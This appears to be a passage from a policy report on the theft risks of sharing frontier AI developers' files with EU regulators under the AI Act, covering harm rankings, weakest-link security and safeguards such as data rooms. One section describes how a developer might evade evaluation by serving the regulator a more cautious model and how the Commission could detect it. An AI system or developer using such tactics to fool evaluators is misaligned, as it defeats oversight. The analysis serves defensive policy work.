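The last row shows why percentages can mislead. Sharing adds the same amount to expected loss whether a developer has excellent security or is careless, but that amount would more than double the careful developer's loss and raise the careless one's by less than a quarter. The careful developer has more reason to complain that regulators are now its main weakness.

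### Which information would do the most harm

The harm figures above are guesses, but ranking kinds of information by harm is easier than giving each a number. This ranking runs from most to least harmful and assumes a frontier model whose weights are secret.

| Information | Who would mainly suffer from a theft | What could limit the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model weights | The public and the developer | Very little, until newer models make the stolen one less useful |
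| 2. Detailed description of how the developer protects its weights | The developer, and the public if a thief then takes the weights | The developer can change its defences if it learns of the theft |
| 3. Weaknesses that the developer has not fixed | Users of the model and people affected by its misuse | A fix |
| 4. Results of tests for dangerous capabilities | The public | Leaving out working instructions |
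| 5. Trade secrets about training and data | The developer | Competitors may discover the same methods anyway |
| 6. Routine documentation | Hardly anyone | Much of it is already public |

The harm from losing a security description is roughly the increase in the chance that someone steals the weights, multiplied by the harm of losing them. If a stolen description raised that chance from 5% to 15%, and losing the weights would do 100 units of harm, losing the description would do 10 units of harm. That is half the value of the AI Office's whole file in the earlier example. Losing a two-page outline that contains nothing useful to a thief would do almost no harm.

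The third and fourth rows could easily be swapped. An unfixed weakness that lets anyone switch off a model's safeguards is urgent, but the developer may fix it within days. A test result showing that a model gives novices little help with biological weapons is almost harmless, but a transcript of the model giving correct instructions could remain dangerous for decades.

Some information, such as the job applications in a hiring tool's training data, would mostly hurt people with no connection to the developer if it were stolen. A more serious example comes from a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published with OpenAI on 5 December 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and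 decided not to publish their methods.

According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. The US National Security Agency was more worried, calling the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). By contrast, Anthropic had published two earlier discoveries in full in July, including a new attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

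Findings like the December ones could be as sensitive as model weights. A developer cannot fix a flaw in the mathematics that banks, hospitals and governments depend on. Those organisations have to move to different cryptography, and even Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027 to do so. There is no public sign that the AI Office has the details. But cyber offence is one of the systemic risks that model providers must assess, so a similar finding could end up in a model report or in the answer to a request for information. The developer would then have less at stake than the public, and could not be relied on to object if the finding were shared too widely.

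### Is a secret only as safe as its least careful holder?

Critics of wide sharing can draw on Hirshleifer (1983), *From weakest-link to best-shot*. He compared "weakest-link" cases, in which a group's protection depends on whoever contributes least, with "best-shot" cases, in which only the largest contribution counts. He found that people tend to contribute too little in both, but that the problem is milder in weakest-link cases, where nobody can rely on others to make up for their own neglect.

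*System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) applied the idea to computer security. In its model, each participant decides how much effort to put into security by comparing the cost of that effort with their benefit from a safe system. In a weakest-link system, the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines everyone's security. The others gain nothing by being more careful than that participant, since a thief would go through the least careful one.

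Varian also found that adding participants doesn't affect security if they are all identical, but weakens it if some find security harder to maintain than others do, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds it very hard. Europe's AI regulators resemble the second case, since they range from large national agencies to small offices with few technical staff.

The result for identical participants differs from that of the earlier formula, in which 27 identical authorities were much riskier than one, because the two models assume different attackers. The formula describes scattered attacks, in which each authority is another chance for a theft. The weakest-link model describes an attacker who finds the least secure holder and concentrates on it. Suppose each of the 27 authorities has a 2% risk of theft, and then one authority's risk rises to 10%. The chance of at least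 one theft rises from 42% to 47% under scattered attacks, and from 2% to 10% if the attacker always picks the weakest holder.

A foreign intelligence service that can work out who holds the document is more like the second attacker. In that case, one badly protected recipient adds more risk of theft than ten well-protected ones.

Incentives make the problem worse. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, writes in O'Reilly's *Economics of Security* that systems often fail because those who could protect them do not suffer the consequences of failure. An authority that loses a developer's file would be embarrassed, but the developer would lose its secrets. Varian proposes setting a standard of due care and making anyone who falls below it pay for the failure. Article 78 sets a vague standard, but the Act has no penalty for an authority that fails to meet it.

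The weakest-link model assumes that every holder has something worth stealing. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags et al., 2008) added a "weakest target" model for attacks that single out the least protected participant. This model fits partial files better. If a small authority holds only an extract about age discrimination, a thief who breaks in gets only that extract, however poor the authority's security is. If the authority held a full copy, it would be the weakest link for the developer's whole file.

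### Cheaper attacks on small targets

A small authority used to have some protection because skilled hackers had more worthwhile targets. AI tools weaken that protection. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that attackers were combining freely available hacking software with cheap AI models. The tools work quickly, search thoroughly and cost little to run on many targets at once. The NCSC said attackers could now take only minutes to find a forgotten password or key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

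In a simple model in Varian's paper, an attacker gives up if the ratio of the attack's cost to the prize is high enough compared with the ratio of the defender's protection cost to the potential loss. Cheaper attacks therefore make small prizes worth pursuing. They also let an attacker try every authority without knowing which one holds a document.

The October attack on the Commission shows that large bodies are targets too. It was the first attack using an AI tool that the EU had reported, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026). The attackers reportedly used ARTEX, an open-source hacking tool released only in July. The FBI has warned that some ARTEX attacks went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours, Martin reported. At that speed, an authority without overnight staff could lose its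 files between one working day and the next.

But small authorities can still defend themselves. The NCSC found that the attackers were using familiar weaknesses, that their tools were easy to detect, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Someone still has to watch for signs of an attack, though, and future tools may be harder to detect.

Experts disagree somewhat about whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects it to favour attackers at least in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) describes a more hopeful letter from August. Its signatories predicted more attacks, and more complicated ones, but argued that AI was already helping defenders fix weaknesses that had built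 up over years. Both could be right, because a developer with a large security team can use AI to find its own flaws, while a small authority may have nobody to install the fixes.

If AI tools tripled each authority's risk of theft to 6% and left the other holders' risks unchanged, the chance of at least one theft from the 27 authorities would rise from 42% to 81%. Their expected loss would rise from 0.54 to 1.62, still about a third of the developer's, provided the authorities hold only extracts.

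### False requests in an authority's name

A thief may be able to trick a document's holder into handing it over, without breaking into the place where it is stored. In the United States, police can send technology companies an "emergency data request" when someone's life may be in danger. These requests largely bypass official review (Krebs on Security, 2022). The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) warned that criminals were sending false requests from hacked American and foreign government email accounts. According to TechSpot, a hacker who tricked the telecoms company Charter by posing as a sheriff's office told *Wired* that it "took all of 20 minutes".

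Verified portals help, but they can fail. *Cybercrime group accessed Google Law Enforcement Request System (LERS)* (Paganini, 2025) reports that criminals created a fake account on the portal through which Google receives law enforcement requests. Google shut the account down.

The same trick would be harder to use against a frontier developer under the AI Act. The Act has no emergency procedure that skips the usual checks, and a request for information must state its legal basis and purpose. Large developers mostly deal with a single supervisor, the AI Office, and probably know its staff. A thief would also have to get the developer to send its reply outside the Commission's usual channel.

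Providers of high-risk systems are easier to deceive. Many are small firms that have never dealt with their regulator, and dozens of authorities across Europe could plausibly write to them. The public lists of authorities are also incomplete, so a firm in Lyon might struggle to check whether an unfamiliar office in another country has the power to request its files. This danger grows with the number of authorities that can make requests, even if very few ever receive a document.

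### Why 27 full copies are unlikely

The 42% figure does not normally apply to general-purpose models under the Act, because the AI Office supervises their providers and passes on only what a national authority needs for an investigation. For a typical model document, the realistic comparison is between the risk with one holder and the risk with two or three, plus any outside experts.

This defence works less well for AI systems, because details of a faulty product or the findings of the Office's experts can go to many national authorities at once. But many of these details are less dangerous than a frontier developer's security plans.

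Partial copies also offer less protection if a thief can combine them. One authority might hold results on discrimination, another a description of the training data, and a third an account of an incident. Together, these could reveal more about a model than any of the authorities intended to share. Dividing a file protects its most dangerous details, such as how the developer secures the model's weights, only if every extract leaves them out.

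### Developers already share their secrets

Developers already share information with outsiders, including cloud companies, software suppliers, lawyers, contractors and testers. If 20 such organisations each hold a copy of a document, and each has a 2% yearly risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 33%. Adding the AI Office with a 3% risk raises it to 35%. The Office's copy matters more if the developer has never shared the document.

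This argument is strong for commercial contracts and technical documents that already circulate widely, but weak for the most dangerous information. A developer may let 20 suppliers see parts of its network without giving any of them a complete account of its defences, and a regulator's request could put that account in one file for the first time. The developer can also choose its suppliers, inspect their security and stop working with them, but it cannot choose its regulator.

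If a developer's suppliers already hold a document, the regulator's copy accounts for a smaller share of the total expected loss from theft, but the expected loss from that copy does not fall by much. A theft from the AI Office would do less harm if someone had already stolen the same document elsewhere, but the developer would already have been harmed by the earlier theft.

### The danger of a single store

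Whether keeping all files at the AI Office is safer than spreading them among many bodies depends on if the files would be copied or divided. Giving ten authorities the same file creates ten chances to steal it, while giving each authority a different file creates no extra copies.

Suppose ten developers each have a regulatory file whose theft would do 20 units of harm. If the AI Office holds all ten files and has a 3% yearly risk of losing them together, the expected loss is 3% × 200, or 6 units a year. If ten authorities hold one file each, and each has the same 3% risk, the expected loss is also 6 units a year. Splitting the files raises the yearly chance of at least one theft from 3% to 26%, but a single theft then normally exposes only one developer.

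A central store is therefore safer on average only if its defences are better. They may well be, because one large office can afford specialists that ten small ones cannot. If the central store's risk fell to 1%, the expected loss would fall to 2. But skilled attackers will also try harder to reach a store that contains every leading developer's secrets, because it is worth much more to them. Three publicly disclosed attacks on the Commission in 2026 suggest that attackers already target it often, though none is known to have reached AI developers' files.

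Losing all the files at once could also do more harm than losing them separately. A thief with security descriptions from ten developers could compare them and attack the company with the weakest defences. The AI Office might therefore be wise to keep some files apart even within its own systems, so that one stolen password does not give access to all of them.

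## Which safeguards would lower the risk, and what would they cost enforcement?

Storing files separately inside the AI Office would hardly hinder enforcement. Most other safeguards slow supervision or make its findings less reliable. In the table, "required" means the Act or the rules made under it mandate the safeguard, and "permitted" means authorities may choose to adopt it.

| Safeguard | Status under the AI Act | What it protects best | Main cost to supervision |
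|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for less | Required, though less clearly for models | Everything the authority leaves out | Missed problems and repeat requests |
| Reading documents on the provider's premises | Default for some police and migration systems; otherwise permitted | Descriptions of security | Slow reading and weaker evidence |
| Testing models on the provider's machines | Permitted | Model weights | The provider may watch or shape the test |
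| Splitting files among staff | Permitted, and partly required by the Commission's own security rules | Large files | Officials may miss connections |
| Showing a case file only to named advisers | Normal method in cases that may lead to a fine | Secrets of rivals and victims | The accused company cannot read everything itself |
| Withholding documents from an insecure authority | No express rule | Copies in weak hands | Stalled national cases |
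| Fixed deletion dates | Omitted | Old files | Lost evidence |
| Verified channels | Signatures required for the Commission in some cases; no rule for national authorities | Files of small firms | A short delay |
| Telling providers of a breach | Omitted | Descriptions of security and unfixed weaknesses | False alarms |

### Asking for less

Sending authorities less material reduces how much they can lose. In the earlier invented example, giving 27 national authorities short extracts instead of the AI Office's full file cut their combined expected loss by 95%. No other safeguard reduces the risk nearly as much for so little money. But officials often can't tell which pages matter until they have read them.

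The AI Office could lower the risk by requesting information in stages. It could first ask for a two-page outline of how a developer guards its model weights, and demand details only where the outline raises doubts. This would take longer, and the developer could leave anything that looks bad out of the outline. CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to examine models in similar stages, starting with documents, treating any access to the model as "a measure of last resort", and even then preferring an API to deeper access. The Commission did not write that order into the implementing rules. A strict order would have slowed urgent cases, where officials may already have good reason to think that documents or an API will not be enough.

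### Reading documents where they are

The second part of Article 78(3) of the Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires police, immigration and asylum authorities to keep technical documentation on their premises when they are themselves the providers of high-risk systems for biometrics, law enforcement or migration control. The market surveillance authority can see the documentation immediately on request or obtain a copy, but only staff with the appropriate security clearance may read either.

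This rule is narrower than it first appears. A police force is the provider if it developed the system, or had a contractor develop it, for use under the force's own name. If the force buys a finished product, the company that made it holds the technical file and the rule does not apply. The rule also leaves out border control authorities, although the first part of the same paragraph mentions them, so a border agency would have to argue that it counts as a police or immigration authority. The supervisor can still insist on a copy, so the rule makes copying the exception but does not prevent it.

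Article 78 has no such rule for frontier developers and does not explain why, although a thief could do more harm with a description of how a developer protects its model weights than with the technical file of a tool that sorts asylum applications. The most likely reason is political. National governments negotiated the Act, and Article 346 TFEU already lets them withhold information if they think disclosure would harm their essential security interests, while developers had no comparable right.

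A French supervisor can also reach a French police station in an hour or two, while the AI Office would have to send people to California or persuade the developer to bring the documents to its EU representative. The Office also needs to compare developers with each other, which is hard to do from memory. A company under investigation and a police force whose system discriminates both have a motive to alter their files, so that risk does not distinguish the two cases.

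The AI Office could still use this method for a few very sensitive documents, since Article 91 does not oblige it to take a copy of every document it wants to read. Alteration is the easiest problem to solve. Officials could record a cryptographic hash of each document they read, a short string of characters computed from the file that changes if even one word is changed. If the case later went to court, the Office could demand the document and check that its hash matched. A hash cannot replace a document that the developer has destroyed, however, so the method works badly against a company the Office has reason to distrust.

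Requiring security clearances would be harder. Vetting by national authorities can take months, and many of the best evaluators are academics who may come from outside the EU. The delay seems acceptable for the most detailed security descriptions, which perhaps five officials need to read, but requiring clearances for all technical documentation would nearly halt supervision.

### Testing on the developer's machines

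If evaluators work on the developer's own computers, which the European Commission's implementing rules permit, the model's weights stay where they are and testing doesn't create a second place to steal them from. However, the developer controls the equipment and might watch the tests, which is why the Commission may order it to switch off logging. The developer might also influence the tests, for instance by giving the Commission's account a more cautious version of the model than its customers use.

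The rules forbid technical or other constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation", but the Commission would first have to detect them. It could put the same questions to the model through an ordinary customer's account and compare the answers with those from its evaluation. Answers vary from one run to the next, so a difference would not prove cheating, but a large and consistent one would justify asking for deeper access. This check does not work for a model the developer uses only internally.

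With an open-weight model the problem mostly disappears, because the Commission can download the weights and test them on its own hardware.

### Splitting files among staff

The Commission's general security rules already limit sensitive documents to staff who need them. The AI Office could also divide each developer's file by subject, so that a specialist in biological risk would see the biological tests and only one or two people would see how the developer protects its model weights. A stolen password would then expose only part of one file.

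But faults often show up only when someone compares documents. An official who reads that a safeguard passed every test may not know that a colleague has an incident report showing it failed. Somebody has to see the whole file, and that person becomes the obvious target. The unit that supervises the most capable models is also small, so each member would still have access to many parts. Splitting the file therefore works best for descriptions of physical and network security, because few other judgements depend on them.

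### Showing a case file to outsiders

A company facing a fine has a right to see the evidence, and some of that evidence may contain another company's secrets. If the Commission accused one developer of weak testing, the case file might include a rival's test results or the server logs of a company that the developer's model had attacked.

Article 8 of the implementing rules sets two levels of access to the Commission's file. Once the Commission has sent its preliminary findings, the accused company receives the documents those findings mention, with other people's secrets redacted. A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read every document on the file without redactions. The company must give the Commission their names in advance, and none may be its employee. They may use what they read only for that case and related proceedings under the Act, and may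 not share it with anyone who has not signed the same terms.

If these advisers find something their client needs to see, they have one week to ask for a redacted version they can pass on, or for permission to add another adviser. The Commission grants such requests only exceptionally, when the defence could not do without the material. Internal documents of the Commission, the scientific panel and national authorities stay outside the file unless the Commission needs them to prove its case.

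The arrangement comes from competition law. In the *Solvay* case on soda ash (T-30/91, 1995), the Court of First Instance annulled a Commission decision because officials had decided on their own which documents would be useful to the defence. The Commission then had to open its files more widely, and companies spent months redacting thousands of pages. Two shortcuts developed:

- In a *confidentiality ring*, the companies involved agree that named outside advisers may read the unredacted documents.
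- In a *data room*, advisers work on the Commission's premises and computers, and officials check their notes before the notes leave the building.

In 2023 the Commission turned these practices into binding rules for cases under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms. The AI Act rules follow that wording closely. Unlike in a traditional confidentiality ring, the Commission now sets the terms by decision, so the owner of a secret can no longer prevent disclosure by refusing to agree.

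CCIA Europe called third-party access under the draft "overly broad" and wanted to limit it to people who needed to know. Its members have interests on both sides, because a company may want to read everything when it is accused but want its own documents withheld when a rival is accused. Article 8 controls who the advisers work for and what they do with the documents. The stronger criticism is that it does not require the Commission to check how well a law firm protects its network, as the Commission must for the experts who evaluate models. It also sets no penalty for an adviser who breaks the terms. The rules expressly allow the Commission to use a data room for the most sensitive documents, which would avoid most of this risk.

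This may be the least burdensome safeguard for enforcement, since it replaces months of redaction. The same method would suit the scientific panel, whose members could read documents on the Commission's computers and take away only notes that an official had checked.

### The dispute over reporting software flaws

The EU has already argued at length about sending dangerous information to many public bodies. The Commission's September 2022 draft of the Cyber Resilience Act would have required manufacturers to tell ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours about any software flaw that attackers were already exploiting, even if no fix existed. The Record's *EU governments reject requiring manufacturers to report vulnerabilities to central cyber agency* recounts that Bart Groothuis, a member of the European Parliament, thought this would make ENISA a target for hostile states and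 criminals. National governments wanted manufacturers to report to a response team in their own country, which would pass the report on to other countries' teams through a platform run by ENISA. This made storage less centralised but gave many more people access to the same secret.

In October 2023, 56 experts objected in an open letter, whose signatories included the digital rights group EFF and people from Google, Panasonic and Trend Micro. The letter, published as R Street's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023), warned that dozens of agencies would have a live database of unfixed flaws, which governments might use for spying and thieves might steal. The signatories argued that even brief reports were dangerous, because a skilled attacker who knows that a flaw exists can often work out the rest. They also feared that manufacturers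 would become less willing to hear from researchers if every discovery led to reports to governments. *Balancing risk*, by the industry coalition Cybersecurity Tech Accord, makes much the same case.

The experts wanted the EU to drop the duty. Failing that, they wanted it to delay each report until a fix was public and to forbid agencies from using reports for surveillance or attacks. They also wanted an exemption for flaws that only well-meaning researchers had exploited.

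The experts did not get the timing they wanted. The final law, adopted in 2024, kept the 24-hour deadline and requires the report to go to the national response team and ENISA at the same time. But the legislators limited the duty to flaws that a "malicious actor" has exploited without permission, which leaves out most honest research. Manufacturers also provide the details in stages. According to the August version of ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the first warning need only identify the manufacturer and product and give the report a title. After 72 hours the manufacturer must describe the general nature of the flaw and of the attack. A full description is compulsory only in the final report, due 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. The experts therefore got much of what they wanted for the most dangerous details, but manufacturers must still disclose within 24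 hours that a flaw exists.

### When a national team may delay sharing

The national team that receives a report must normally pass it on without delay to teams in the other countries where the product is on sale. European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) sets out when it may wait. If the problem is the sensitivity of the report, the danger of sharing must outweigh the benefit, restrictions on how recipients handle the report must be inadequate, and at least one of these conditions must apply:

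- The manufacturer expects to have a fix or other effective protection within 72 hours.
- The report contains enough to let someone exploit the flaw, particularly someone with little skill.
- A partial report would give the other teams enough to protect their countries.
- The team is mediating between the manufacturer and whoever found the flaw, and they have not yet agreed to disclosure.

A team may also withhold a report from one country's team if a recent cyberattack casts doubt on that team's ability to keep secrets, or if there is good reason to think its defences are inadequate. The preamble gives outdated software and a serious shortage of resources as examples of inadequate defences. A team that has been attacked can ask for reports again once it declares itself secure, while a team with poor defences has to supply evidence that they have improved. If attackers compromise the platform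 itself, teams may stop using it until ENISA restores it.

According to Springlex's *Article 16 Establishment of a single reporting platform*, the team never has to withhold a report, but if it does, it must immediately give ENISA its reasons and say when it intends to share the report. These delay rules do not include the ban on spying that the experts had asked for.

ENISA receives nearly all the reported information. A manufacturer can ask to withhold most of a 72-hour report from ENISA in "particularly exceptional circumstances", but the national team decides, and the option does not exist for reports of severe incidents, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *ENISA's New Guidance Confirms the Disclosure Delay Is for Vulnerabilities Only* (2026). The EU therefore has both a central store of reports and many recipients.

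### How reporting has worked since September

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting platform opened on 11 September 2026, the day the reporting duty began. Six days earlier, it still had no public address (ComplexDiscovery, *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform*, 2026). Manufacturers have to type each report into a web form, and voluntary reports are not yet possible (Markovic, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, 2026). At launch, the platform's clock could also show a report as overdue before 72 hours had passed. If the platform fails, ENISA advises waiting until it works again.

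According to ENISA's *CRA SRP guidance*, other countries' teams receive the first warning only after an official in the receiving team forwards it by hand. This probably helps confidentiality, because the official can consider whether sharing is safe. But it also means a warning can sit unread over a weekend while attackers use the flaw elsewhere.

It is too early to say whether the experts' fears were justified. As of early December 2026, there were no public figures for how many reports manufacturers had filed or how often teams had delayed sharing, and ENISA's first report on trends may not appear until September 2028. Manufacturers may also be reporting less than they should because, on a plain reading, the law doesn't allow anyone to fine them before December 2027. ENISA's director, Juhan Lepassaar, defends the system by arguing that sharing makes the EU's market more resilient.

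### Withholding documents from an insecure authority

The AI Act has no counterpart to the rule on inadequate national teams. The AI Office's 30-day deadline under Article 75(3) still runs if the authority requesting information has just been hacked, because a break-in does not make the information less relevant to that authority's case. The Office could argue that its duty to protect documents under Article 78 allows it to wait. An express rule allowing the Office to wait would be safer, and it would give governments a reason to pay for better defences.

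Such a rule could easily do harm. If the French authority investigating the hiring tool from Lyon were hacked, and the AI Office then withheld the developer's test results for six months, the tool might keep ranking older women too low throughout. A developer would also have an incentive to exaggerate an authority's weaknesses to delay a case. The Office could avoid most of the delay by letting a French official read the results in Brussels, or on a screen that does not allow downloads.

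### Deleting files on a fixed date

Article 78 sets no date for deletion, although the risk of theft grows with every year that an authority keeps a file.

The implementing rules give the Commission several reasons to keep files for longer. It has between five and ten years to impose a fine, and another five to collect it. It can also reopen a closed case if the information behind its decision was incomplete or misleading, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. CCIA Europe argued that this leaves companies in permanent uncertainty, and asked the Commission to reopen cases only when it finds significant new evidence. It also wanted investigative steps to pause the five-year period for imposing a fine instead of restarting it. Both proposals would have weakened the case for keeping old files, although neither was about security.

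Early deletion can hurt the accused as well as the Commission, because it may destroy a document that would have cleared a developer. A sensible compromise is to set a review date for each file and move the dangerous parts to storage without a network connection when nobody is using them. That preserves the evidence and prevents most remote theft, though it causes some inconvenience. The Office has even less need to keep technical documentation, since the provider must keep it up to date and its EU representative must hold a copy for ten years, so the Office could delete its own copy and ask again.

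### Checking that a request is real

Article 14 of the implementing rules requires a qualified electronic signature on documents that the Commission and developers send each other. A developer can therefore check the signature on a letter that appears to come from the Commission, and a thief who has stolen only an official's email password cannot produce one. The AI Office has good reason to sign ordinary requests for information too, whether or not the article covers them.

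National authorities have no equivalent duty under the Act, and the small firms they write to are the easiest to fool. Each country could publish a telephone number or website where a firm can confirm that a request is genuine. This would delay enforcement by perhaps a day.

According to ENISA, users of its platform must log in with two proofs of identity, but someone whose link to a manufacturer is still unconfirmed can file up to 20 reports in the manufacturer's name. That is a reasonable compromise when a 24-hour deadline leaves no time to confirm the link first, but a request for a technical file is rarely so urgent.

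### Telling developers about a breach

Neither the Act nor the implementing rules require an authority to tell a developer that someone has stolen its documents. The Cyber Resilience Act has a similar gap. If attackers break into the reporting platform, ENISA must inform the Commission and the national response teams, but it is not required to inform the manufacturers whose products' unfixed flaws may be described in the stolen reports.

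EU data protection law offers a better model. A company that handles personal data on another's behalf must tell that company about a breach "without undue delay". The same duty in the AI Act would be most valuable for descriptions of a developer's security measures, because a developer that learns of the theft within days can change its passwords, procedures and network before the thief uses the description. If the model's weights were stolen, a warning would come too late to do much good.

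Officials may object that early warnings alert the attackers and disturb the investigation, and the Commission gave a similar reason for its four weeks of silence after the October attack. But a confidential call to the affected developer carries less of that risk than a press release, and the rules could allow a short delay where investigators show that they need it. False alarms are a more serious drawback, because in the first days an authority often doesn't know which files the intruders opened, and a developer might rebuild its defences for nothing. Most developers would presumably still prefer an early warning. The AI Office could promise one in every request it sends, without waiting for a change in the law.
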